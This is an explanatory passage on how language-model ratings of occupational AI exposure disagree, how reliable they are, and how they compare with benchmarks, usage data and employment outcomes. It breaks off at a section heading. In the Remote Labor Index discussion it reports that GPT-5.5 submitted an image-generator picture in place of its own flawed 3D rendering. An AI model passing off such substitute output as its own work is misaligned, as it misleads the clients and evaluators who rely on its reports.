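The range of 14 to 51 percent probably covers only direct exposure, meaning tasks that a chatbot speeds up without added software. Yin calls it "high direct exposure" in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), though that article gives the range as a share of occupations and the working paper gives it as a mean. The reported scores also fit this reading. GPT-4's labels average about 0.35 if software-dependent tasks get half credit and about 0.14 if they get none. The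 Financial Times reports that GPT-5's scores were roughly twice GPT-4's and that Claude's were the highest. Doubling 0.35 would put GPT-5 at about 0.70, well above Claude's 0.51, while doubling 0.14 would put it at about 0.28. GPT-4 and the human annotators had also agreed least on direct exposure in 2023.

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate the effect of exposure on employment. With data on individuals, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold between models. With data on counties, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant.

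Two raters' scores can give results of different sizes even when the raters agree perfectly on the order of occupations. Suppose one rater scores four occupations 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives each half that score. The first rater puts two occupations above 0.5 and the second puts none. A regression on the second rater's raw scores also gives a coefficient twice as large, because one point on that scale equals two points on the first. But rescaling can't reverse a coefficient's sign, so the county result must reflect some disagreement about which jobs are more exposed.

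### Nine models and British jobs

In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025, since updated with 2026 models and data), Henseke, Davies and colleagues used a survey in which British workers say how important 44 general activities are in their jobs. They paired each activity with each of 25 occupation groups, which gave 1,100 cells. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai rated every cell.

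The rubric kept the four labels from 2023 but lowered the required time saving from 50 to 25 percent. Each model also assigned probabilities to the labels instead of choosing one. Probabilities can reflect that an activity like "problem solving" includes some work that a chatbot speeds up and some that it doesn't. Henseke and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each worker, giving more weight to the activities the worker considered important.

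Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. Mean exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. Because these means are all a little below the 0.5 cutoff, a modest shift in a rater's scores can move many jobs above it.

Every rater placed the most skilled occupation group, on average, between the 66th and 72nd percentiles of exposure, and the least skilled between the 12th and 15th. The ranks of single occupations varied more between raters. Media professionals ranked anywhere from first to 15th out of 78, partly because the survey included only 34 of them. Henseke and colleagues used ranks for all their later analyses and treated the number of highly exposed jobs as dependent on each rater's calibration.

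### Why one study found stable rankings and the other didn't

Yin told Northwestern that the models' "rankings barely correlate with each other", which seems to contradict both the British result and Yin's own later work. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) compared occupation scores from the same four models under the same 2023 rubric, and every pair correlated above 0.88.

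Much of the conflict probably comes from the level of aggregation. The 57 percent agreement is for labels on single tasks, and disagreements about tasks partly cancel out in occupation scores, as they did between GPT-4 and the human raters. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, found the same pattern when three models applied a different rubric. The models' scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks and at about 0.97 across occupations.

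The rubric and the scale, rather than aggregation, can explain why the British rankings were stable for single cells. Henseke and colleagues also had a model apply the original 2023 rubric, which allows only one label per cell. Its ranking correlated at 0.57 with the same model's ranking under the new rubric, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. Raising the time threshold to 50 percent while keeping the probabilities left the rank correlation at 0.90. Most of the drop therefore came from other changes to the rubric, most obviously the single label.

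Requiring raters to choose a single label can turn small differences of opinion into large differences in score. If two raters are nearly undecided about whether a task needs extra software, one may choose direct exposure and the other software-dependent exposure. Their scores are then 1 and 0.5, or 1 and 0 if only direct exposure counts. If they had given probabilities for each label instead, their scores would have been close. Yin's remark doesn't specify a score or a unit, but it fits direct-exposure labels on tasks better than occupation averages.

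### Random error and differences between raters

Henseke and colleagues write the score that rater $r$ gives to cell $c$ as

$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r),$$

where $G_c^*$ is the true exposure. The term $u_c(r)$ is the erratic part of a rating, including chance variation from one run to the next, and $\delta_c(r)$ is a systematic tendency of a particular vendor's models or model version. The term $b_c$ is an error that all raters share.

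Each source of variation was changed separately to estimate how much it affects the ranking. A reliability of 1 means that the ratings put the cells in the same order.

| What changed | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average | Ratings in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed for Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.992 | 5 |
| Random seed for GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.976 | 5 |
| Wording of the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.956 | 4 |
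| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 | 0.963 | 5 |
| Vendor | 0.756 | 0.903 | 3 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.745 | 0.897 | 3 |

Rerunning one model is a poor test of reliability because it measures only the smallest source of variation. Replacing one Google model with another changed the ranking about as much as replacing it with a competitor's model.

Random error can still matter for single labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) raised the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, from 0 to 1, and more than 20 percent of the task labels changed. When the models also received relevant news articles and research abstracts, fewer than 1.6 percent changed. The evidence made the ratings more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, because models that read the same overoptimistic article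 may all repeat its mistake.

Averaging over raters reduces both $u$ and $\delta$. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the standard formula for the average of $k$ ratings is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

The nine models have a single-rater reliability of 0.75, so their average has a reliability of $6.75/7 \approx 0.96$.

### Carrying the disagreement into an estimate

A study that uses one model's scores reports a standard error for its sample of workers or job adverts, as if the scores were exact. Henseke and colleagues instead ran each analysis nine times, once per rater, and reported the range. They also averaged the nine estimates and calculated a combined variance with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

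$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B.$$

Here $W$ is the average sampling variance of the estimates, $B$ is the variance between them, and $m$ is the number of raters. The square root of $T$ is the standard error.

The pay estimate changed little with the rater. It compares occupations roughly 50 percentiles apart in exposure, using data on 279,709 employees. From 2023 to early 2026, hourly pay in the more exposed occupation was about 2 percent lower, relative to the less exposed one, than in 2022. The nine estimates ranged from 1.8 to 2.2 percent, and disagreement between raters accounted for 5 percent of the combined variance. But the pay gap had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, so the result is not evidence that AI caused the relative decline, even though it holds across raters.

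The estimate for job adverts depended heavily on the rater once the analysis accounted for remote work. Before that adjustment, new postings had fallen in more exposed occupations under all nine sets of scores, by 0.137 log points on average, or about 13 percent. Exposure was closely correlated (0.82) with whether a job can be done from home, so Henseke and colleagues allowed postings for remote-friendly occupations to follow their own path over time. The scores from seven raters then produced significantly positive estimates, the highest of them 0.167, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o produced −0.015 and −0.008.

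The average estimate was 0.094 with a standard error of 0.069, and disagreement among raters accounted for 98 percent of the variance. Sampling error alone would have given a standard error of about 0.01, because the data cover 1.26 million combinations of occupation, district and quarter. A researcher who used only one rater could have published a precise positive effect or no effect, depending on the rater. The control for remote work probably made the choice of rater matter more, because it removed much of what the raters' scores had in common and left the parts on which they differed.

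Henseke and colleagues call this use of Rubin's formula a heuristic. The nine models are not a random sample of possible raters, so the resulting interval doesn't support definite conclusions about what a tenth model would give.

### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

Raters who agree on every label can still produce different counts of exposed workers if they weight software-dependent tasks differently. Eloundou and colleagues gave these tasks a weight of 0.5. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a later study by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, had seven models rate 18,796 tasks and recalculated the number of exposed US workers for weights from 0 to 1.

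| Credit for software-dependent tasks | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4's 2023 labels (millions) | Workers above 0.5, seven models with evidence (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The newer index counts two and a half times as many exposed workers as the 2023 labels do when tasks that need added software or image tools get no credit, but a third fewer when those tasks get full credit. GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in the classes that need these tools, while the seven newer models put 12 to 24 percent there. But six of the seven labeled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did.

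The weight can also change how occupations rank. Another version of the new index, adjusted to match records of how people use Claude, has a rank correlation with the 2023 scores of 0.92 at half credit and 0.54 at zero credit.

The three researchers also had the seven models rate every task without evidence. The full version supplied news and research passages and data on working conditions, and told the models to split each task into parts and label it by the part that takes the most time. The share of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 was 52.8 percent without the added evidence and instructions and 29.9 percent with them. Because the full version added everything at once, the comparison can't show whether the news articles or the instructions caused the drop.

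Henseke and colleagues tried to infer the weight on software-dependent tasks by comparing how strongly each kind of exposure predicted workers' reported use of AI. Eight raters' labels implied weights between −0.08 and 0.73, with an average of 0.33, and the ninth's implied 2.04. An index with each rater's implied weight predicted use almost exactly as well as one with a weight of 0.5. This method can estimate how much software-dependent tasks count toward use now, but not how much credit to give software that firms may build later.

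### What the indices agree about

High correlations between indices can be falsely reassuring, because any sensible index ranks roofers below accountants. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built an index of how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning. Three models first judged whether each task needs a physical body, and tasks that do scored zero. In the main ratings, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 44 percent of tasks scored zero for this reason.

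Across all tasks, the occupation scores correlated at 0.912 with GPT-4's beta scores from 2023. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink dropped the physical tasks from both indices, the correlation fell to 0.379. The correlation with the human-rated beta scores fell from 0.854 to −0.102. The two indices measure different things, so a low correlation among desk tasks doesn't mean that either is wrong. A chatbot may save an editor a lot of time, for example, even though good editing is hard to score automatically, as training would require. But the 0.912 correlation across all tasks is not evidence that the indices agree about editors.

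Ogut and Yin's results support the same conclusion. They combined 232 O\*NET attributes, none of which mentions AI, into the single dimension that best summarizes the differences between occupations. Reading comprehension and email use are at one end, and strength and manual dexterity are at the other. This dimension has a rank correlation of 0.87 with their combined AI exposure score.

Raters also agree most about physical work. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) had fourteen models score Chinese job adverts on several dimensions. A single model's reliability was 0.92 for manual skill, 0.81 for exposure to language models, and 0.57 for how much a job's human skills complement AI.

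Two indices can agree more when they measure the same technology. In the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), overall exposure to automation correlates at only 0.22 with GPT-4's scores from 2023, but the share of that exposure from systems like language models correlates at 0.78. Some published indices therefore disagree because they measure different technologies, and averaging them would hide that difference. Ogut and Yin dropped Webb's patent measure from their combined score for this reason.

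### Human experts, and errors that all raters share

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison with human experts in *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market*, which first appeared in 2023. They recruited experts in economics and AI and compared the experts' scores with those of GPT-4 and two Chinese models, GLM and InternLM.

Each model rated 1,606 occupations from their official descriptions, giving each occupation a single label. Chen and colleagues averaged eight runs per model, which should have removed most of the random error. The models still differed widely. GLM's mean score was 0.44, GPT-4's 0.24 and InternLM's 0.18, and the correlations between them were only 0.19 to 0.29. Across 63 broader occupation groups, the correlations rose to between 0.31 and 0.59. The use of old models and a single label per occupation probably both contributed to the low correlations.

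The average of the three models had a correlation of 0.65 with the experts' average, which is moderate agreement. Their questions differed slightly. The experts estimated the proportion of labor that language models could save, whereas the models judged whether a worker could halve the time.

Adding human raters helps only if their mistakes differ from the models'. Averaging more raters does not reduce the error they share, $b_c$ in the equation. Henseke and colleagues point out that language models were probably trained on the academic and policy literature on AI exposure, so their ratings may reflect prevailing beliefs about which jobs AI affects. Yin and colleagues call the method circular because the technology being studied also produces the ratings.

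Statistical checks on the raters can't detect an error that all of them share. After removing what their four models had in common, Ogut and Yin found correlations below 0.1 between the remaining errors. This is good evidence that the models don't share errors beyond that common part, but an error made by all four would be in the part Ogut and Yin removed. Likewise, the reliability of 0.96 for nine raters measures how consistent their average is, and it would be just as high if all nine overrated the same tasks.

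The British index correlates at 0.758 with the human ratings in Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 index and at 0.753 with the GPT-4 ratings, so its agreement with the older index doesn't depend on a language model having produced both. This is only a partial check, because the annotators may have shared the beliefs about AI expressed in the texts the models learned from. If the annotators and the models all underrated AI at the same tasks, comparing their ratings would not reveal it.

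## Were the raters right about what AI could do?

Comparing the labels with what AI systems later did can reveal mistakes that all the raters shared, and the 2013 labels are old enough for this comparison. Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over transport, production and office work first, perhaps within a decade or two, and creative and social work only after a plateau of unknown length. Two decades from 2013 is 2033, so it is too early to judge some of the labels.

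A label of 1 required machines to do every task in an occupation, so a 0 is also much easier to defend. The 0 for physicists would be correct even if AI did all of their theoretical work, because someone would still have to run the experiments. It therefore makes sense to judge Frey and Osborne's theory of the bottlenecks separately from the labels.

| Work (2013 label) | Expected in 2013 | Verdict in late 2026 |
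|---|---|---|
| Writing and images made to order | Hard, because creative | Wrong |
| Original research (physicists, 0) | Hard, because creative | Wrong about mathematics, but the label stands |
| Design (fashion designers, 0) | Hard, because creative | Right so far |
| Conversation in text | Hard, because social | Wrong |
| Care in person (physicians, 0) | Hard, because social | Right so far |
| Persuasion in person | Hard, because social | Undecided |
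| Office work (data entry keyers, 1) | Soon automatable | Mostly right |
| Driving (taxi drivers, 1) | Soon automatable | Right in some cities |
| Moving goods in warehouses | Soon automatable | Right |
| Washing dishes (dishwashers, 1) | Soon automatable | Undecided |

### Creative work

Language models got around the obstacle Frey and Osborne saw in creative work, which was the need to define a valuable idea. The models learned from examples and from people's reactions to their output, so nobody had to write down what makes a good advertisement. When AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own) first attempted paid freelance projects, their few successes included logos, advertisements, sound effects and reports, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

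The raters were most clearly wrong about mathematics. In 2026, OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra together with two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Frey and Osborne's paper gave a reason to expect something like this, since they thought computers did well wherever someone can measure success, and a proof is either correct or not. But they also treated originality as a barrier. Research mathematics needs originality and has a clear test of success, and the bottleneck variables could represent only the need for originality.

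The raters' 0 for fashion designers looks safer. The closest evidence is a freelance project that asked for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models had, but the reviewers still found it unprofessional because the prongs were crude. This was one project, and it involved jewelry rather than a clothing collection, so it shows at most that the rating has been right so far.

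### Conversation and care

In 2013, Frey and Osborne argued that computers struggled with social interaction even when it was reduced to plain text. That is no longer true. Customer service representatives have the second-highest score of any occupation in Anthropic's measure of the work people already do with Claude, at 70.1 percent according to the technology news site The Decoder. Much of this use comes from companies that have built Claude into their own software.

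Physicians are a different case, because a model can answer a patient's question without being able to examine the patient. Newer exposure ratings for physicians are also lower than GPT-4's were in 2023. *Who Counts as Exposed?* adjusts one version of its index to match Claude use, and in that version general pediatricians score 0.05, down from 0.48 in the 2023 ratings.

Persuasion is harder to judge. A model can write a persuasive letter, but it is unclear whether it could replace someone who has to persuade a group in person, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that requires direct contact with clients.

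### Offices, roads and kitchens

The labels for office work have held up fairly well. Data entry keyers score 67 percent in Anthropic's measure, and their main task, reading documents and entering the data, is already heavily automated. Market research analysts and paralegals were both labeled 1 in 2013. Between the 2023 index and the adjusted 2026 one, market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Coelli and Borland had doubted the label for market research analysts because the job involves gathering data. The newer scores support the 2013 labels, but they are ratings too, and none of these figures means that machines can do the whole job.

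The 2013 label for taxi drivers, a 1 for automatable, was wrong if it referred to the technology of the time, since no car could then carry passengers without someone ready to take the wheel. If it allowed for another 10 to 20 years of progress, it was right about the driving. By 2025, Waymo was selling rides in cars with no driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other US cities. Those cars make the left turns across traffic that Levy and Murnane had thought too complicated for explicit rules. They don't lift luggage or help a passenger out of a wheelchair, so the label is still not strictly correct for the whole job.

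Robots that do manual work are further behind, but they have begun to improve quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best control program completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent by late November. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved.

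Playground extrapolates the gains since September and projects that by late 2027 the best system could complete about 90 percent of the hardest tasks in one test on physical robots, each in minutes and for about $12. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from. A kitchen pays a dishwasher much less than $12 for a few minutes of work, which is a reason not to buy the robot, but the 2013 label was only about whether the robot could do the job.

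Frey and Osborne's theory of manual work has been more accurate than their labels. They wrote that clutter, irregular objects and recovery from mistakes would hold machines back, which is roughly what happened. But they labeled dishwashing automatable, even though it involves many irregular objects, and their model then treated dexterity as a sign of high automation risk. Warehouses fit both the theory and the predictions because firms changed the buildings to suit the robots, as in the Kiva example.

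### What Frey and Osborne thought in 2023

Frey and Osborne revisited their paper ten years later in the working paper *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. Meyer (2023) reported on it for Fortune in *'Generative AI is not yet an automation technology'* and interviewed Frey. Frey and Osborne kept all three bottlenecks and declined to give a new headline figure. Frey said, "We don't think these bottlenecks will persist indefinitely", but he thought they were still relevant.

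Frey and Osborne later based their argument about social intelligence on meeting in person rather than on conversation. They accepted that AI would take over many jobs done at a distance, such as telemarketing, but "LLMs don't have bodies", so work that depends on meeting people would become more valuable. This claim is narrower than their 2013 one and fits the evidence since then better. It also separates remote from in-person work, which the 2013 variables had combined because O\*NET's score for persuasion doesn't distinguish between a phone call and a meeting.

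They changed their view of creativity less. They wrote that AI does best where people know what to optimize for, and that nobody can say what to optimize for when the goal is something entirely new. Frey expected "sequels rather than breakthroughs". The results on prime numbers count against this as a general rule, though mathematicians do know what counts as a proof. The argument is harder to test for novels and paintings because critics disagree about what counts as a breakthrough.

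They also thought that false statements by language models would confine AI to low-stakes tasks for a while, and that AI still worked better in structured places like automated warehouses than on the open road. Their 2013 labels had put taxi and delivery drivers among the clear cases for automation, so by 2023, shortly before driverless taxis spread to more cities, they had become more cautious about driving. By July 2026, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, described how robotics and generative AI had narrowed all three bottlenecks.

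### Giving the models paid work

Researchers have since found more direct ways to check the ratings, such as giving a model the work and having people judge the result. OpenAI's GDPval does this with tasks, such as writing a legal brief, that come from people working in 44 occupations. In OpenAI's 2025 results, expert graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's on nearly half of the tasks.

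A good GDPval score supports a rating that AI can speed up that kind of task, but it is weak evidence about whole occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, point out that GDPval's 44 occupations are under 5 percent of the US total, and they estimate that its tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. Extending it to every task that raters have labeled would be very expensive.

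The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 larger projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time.

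At launch in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8 percent). The Decoder and some others give 16.1 percent, from an earlier count that covered 218 projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

The index tests something close to the 2013 question, because the agent works without a person. It is a poor test of the 2023 rubric, which asked whether a worker *using* a model would be twice as fast. An agent could fail the ring project by getting the prongs wrong and still save a jeweler a day of modeling. Low scores on the index therefore don't contradict high exposure scores.

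Both tests also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate a digital profession from start to finish. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to find the relevant context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a month later none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. These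 results cover only one small organization's work, judged by its own standard.

The Remote Labor Index also built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, setting the threshold with older models, for which people had accepted 3.3 percent of the work. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Exposure ratings by language models also have a fairly stable order and an unreliable level, but here the human verdicts show that the level was too high. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own misshapen 3D model, and catching this required opening the 3D file.

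Success on the index didn't fall as human completion time rose, which matters for anyone rating tasks by how long they take people. Agents finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used tasks much closer to the ones in exposure indices. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text tasks based on O\*NET. AI capabilities rose broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden mastery of a narrow group of tasks. If so, a set of ratings goes out of date on many tasks at once, with no single breakthrough to mark when it should be replaced. Because the study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, it can be used to identify ratings that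 are too generous but not tasks that raters wrongly dismissed.

### Simulating the time saved

Testing real work is slow and costly, so Wan and colleagues tried to get some of the same detail from a language model. They had the model act as a worker, split a task into steps, and estimate how long each step takes and how much of that time a chatbot would save. They ran this three times for each task and took the median.

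For a restaurant host taking reservations, a model using an updated version of the 2023 rubric estimated the time saved at 80 to 100 percent. The simulation's estimate was 0 to 25 percent, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the booking system can't update the waiting list or call people back.

In the simulation, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks in 46.6 percent of the 857 occupations. Under the rubric, the figure was 68.7 percent. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to the rubric, which lists abilities such as "data analysis" and is written as if the models have them in full. Some of the gap probably comes from the question of how much credit to give software that nobody has connected yet, as in the host's case.

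The simulation explains a rating better than a bare label does. After physical work, the obstacles it identified included live interaction, real-time monitoring, privacy and companies' own closed systems. Someone who does the job can read the steps and object to a particular one, which nobody could do with the Oxford group's label for accountants. But the time estimates are still a language model's guesses, and no one timed a worker. If the model lacks accurate information about how a job is done, its steps will be detailed but wrong. The simulated worker also has only a chatbot, so the results understate what agents can do.

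Wan and colleagues then compared their estimates with records of Claude use. Of the 7,159 tasks where they expected substantial savings, 79.4 percent had little or no use. Another 2,017 tasks had noticeable use, and for 27 percent of these the simulation had predicted savings of less than a quarter. The usage records don't show whether people are using Claude on these tasks without saving much time or the simulation was too pessimistic about them.

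### Counting what people use Claude for

Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published their own measure, observed exposure, in March 2026. It combines records of Claude use with the 2023 ratings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* writes the score of a task $i$ as

$$\tilde r_i = \mathbf{1}\{\text{WorkUsage}_i \ge 100\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\beta_i \ge 0.5\} \times \alpha_i.$$

Each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first requires at least 100 work-related uses in the data, and the second requires a 2023 beta of at least 0.5. The factor $\alpha_i$ runs from 0.5, when people only use Claude to help them, to 1, when Claude does the task by itself. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by an estimate $w_i$ of the time each one takes:

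$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in k} w_i\,\tilde r_i}{\sum_{i \in k} w_i}.$$

A hypothetical clerk has three tasks. Entering invoices takes half the day, and Claude does it alone, so it adds 0.5 to the clerk's score. Writing to suppliers takes 30 percent of the day, and Claude only helps, so it adds half of that, 0.15. Sorting the incoming post takes the remaining 20 percent. GPT-4 rated this task unexposed in 2023, but suppose the clerk now photographs the post and Claude sorts it. The formula still gives the task a 0, so the clerk's score is 0.65. Without the second condition, which excludes tasks rated unexposed, it would be 0.85.

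This filter makes the measure circular as a check on the 2023 ratings, because the only mismatches it can reveal are tasks that were rated as exposed but that people haven't used AI for.

Anthropic's unfiltered usage data are more informative. Tasks with a beta of 0 accounted for only 3 percent of Claude use, and tasks with a beta of 1 for 68 percent. This is good evidence that the 2023 ratings were roughly right about the limits of what AI could do, at least for a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about any single task, since 3 percent of all use could include heavy use of a few tasks that the raters ruled out.

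Among tasks rated as exposed, the ratings do much worse at predicting use. *Who Counts as Exposed?* took 1,863 tasks that GPT-4 had rated as at least partly exposed and tested how well the ratings separated those with recorded Claude use from those without. The AUC was 0.543, barely better than guessing. The newer ratings reached 0.642 to 0.670. This doesn't contradict the 68 percent, which measures volume, because people probably concentrate their use on a few popular tasks such as coding. Knowing that GPT-4 gave a task a 1 instead of a 0.5 barely helps predict whether anyone uses Claude for it.

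Anthropic emphasizes the gap between what is feasible and what people do. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94 percent of tasks are feasible according to the 2023 ratings, while observed exposure is 33 percent. Part of this gap comes from the formula, which would give an occupation a score of only 50 percent if people used Claude for every task but always stayed involved. Use of other companies' models doesn't count either. Some of the rest is slow adoption. For example, authorizing drug refills has a beta of 1 but never appeared in the data, and Anthropic still thinks the rating is right.

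A zero can therefore mean that AI can't do a task, that the law or an employer prevents its use, or that people use something else. About 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including dishwashers, cooks and bartenders. The zero for dishwashers agrees with the 2023 ratings and seems to contradict the 2013 label of 1, but Claude's conversation logs contain no evidence about robots.

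Recorded use doesn't prove a low rating wrong. People demonstrably use Claude for 1,288 tasks in the adjusted 2026 index, and the models rated 304 of them as unexposed. Most of those 304 tasks include some drafting or paperwork but are mainly other work, so Claude can be useful for them every day without halving the time they take.

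## Did the occupations labeled automatable in 2013 lose jobs?

The occupations that Frey and Osborne's model put at high risk gained jobs in the five years after their paper appeared, though fewer than other occupations did. The older division of work into routine and non-routine tasks explained the difference at least as well as their scores did. Later data have been mixed.

### What a fair test needs

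Employment is an indirect test of a capability label, because it depends on what customers buy and what workers cost as well as on what machines can do. Let $N$ be the number of workers in an occupation, $Y$ the amount they produce and $h$ the labor needed per unit:

$$N = hY.$$

If software cuts the labor needed per unit by 20 percent and lower prices raise sales by 40 percent, employment grows by 12 percent, since $0.8 \times 1.4 = 1.12$. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel suggests that something like this happened to laborers who move freight and stock. BLS had projected that their employment would decline slightly from 2008 to 2018, but it grew by 27.5 percent, possibly because of online shopping.

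Rising demand can hide partial automation by keeping employment up. But if machines did all of the work, $h$ would be zero and so would employment, however much customers bought. A label of 1 meant that every task was judged automatable, so growth in such an occupation shows that firms have not handed all of the work to machines, whether or not machines could do it.

Job losses are also hard to interpret. Telemarketers had one of the highest scores in 2013 (0.99), and about half of their jobs disappeared between 2008 and 2018. According to Handel, BLS researchers attributed the decline mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID.

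A fair test therefore has to account for demand, wages and technology adoption. It also needs scores fixed before the outcome is known and a stated time horizon. Frey and Osborne fixed their scores in advance but gave only a loose horizon. Finally, the test should compare the scores with a simpler predictor, because scores that only repeat what economists knew about routine work in 2003 may be accurate but add nothing.

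### Slower growth, and a simpler explanation

Coelli and Borland took 701 of the 702 occupations and compared the 2013 scores with the percentage change in employment from 2013 to 2018. They gave larger occupations more weight. Their basic model was

$$g_k = a + b\,p_k + e_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the growth of occupation $k$, $p_k$ is its probability of computerization and $e_k$ is everything else. They then added the standard categories of routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual work. In another version they added an index of how routine an occupation's tasks are, which was available for 666 occupations.

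| Predictors of growth | Coefficient on the 2013 score | Standard error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −6.59 | 2.40 | 2.4% |
| Score and routine categories | −2.69 | 2.85 | 8.4% |
| Routine categories alone | | | 8.2% |
| Score and routine index | −1.59 | 4.19 | 5.4% |
| Routine index alone | | | 5.3% |

In a model with only the score, an occupation with a probability of 0 grew by about 13 percent over the five years, and one with a probability of 1 grew by about 6.4 percent. The difference is statistically significant, but the score explains very little of the variation in growth. When the categories are added to the model, the score's coefficient shrinks by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The score and categories together explain only 0.2 percentage points more of the variation than the categories alone.

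The coefficient in the second row isn't significant, but that doesn't rule out an effect, because the estimate is compatible with anything from about 8 points slower growth to 3 points faster. The scores and the categories also overlap heavily, which makes it hard for regression to separate their effects. The result still shows that someone who already knew which jobs were routine gained little from the 2013 scores. Measuring growth from 2010, the year of the data behind the scores, leads to the same conclusion, with the coefficient going from −7.05 to +1.90 when the categories are added.

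The scores and the routine scheme differed most on nonroutine manual work, such as cleaning, food service and personal care. The model rated many of these jobs high risk, but the group grew by about 12 percent, as fast as professional and managerial work. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly clerical and sales, grew by about 1 percent. The model rated personal care aides high risk, for example, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

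Coelli and Borland calculate that high-risk occupations as a whole grew by around 7.4 percent, against 10.9 percent for the rest. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.148), so the yes-or-no version of the score, which produced the 47 percent figure, predicted growth worse than the full range of probabilities did.

The labeling flaw that made dexterity look like a sign of risk may be part of the trouble. Coelli and Borland divided employment into thirds by how much perception and manipulation the work requires. The third requiring the least grew 6.3 points more slowly than the middle third, as Frey and Osborne's theory predicts. But the third requiring the most also grew a little more slowly than the middle third, so the results only partly support the theory.

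The pattern looks stronger outside the United States. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarizes a study by Georgieff and Milanez of 38 occupation groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. They used the OECD's 2018 risk scores, which derive from the same 70 hand labels. Employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 percent in the safer half. Five of the six groups that shrank were in the riskier half. The OECD concludes that its scores predicted employment growth well.

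That conclusion is fair, but the brief doesn't compare the scores with any simpler predictor. The riskier half also employed 74 percent of workers with little education, and the share of such people in the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points. Some of the slower growth may therefore reflect a shrinking supply of workers. Employment of food preparation assistants, the riskiest group, grew faster than that of any other group except information technology professionals.

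Across countries, the OECD found no link between average automation risk and employment growth. Countries with higher average risk in 2012 tended to have faster productivity growth afterward. This fits with automation lowering prices and raising demand, but with so few countries, many other explanations are possible.

### Did anything speed up?

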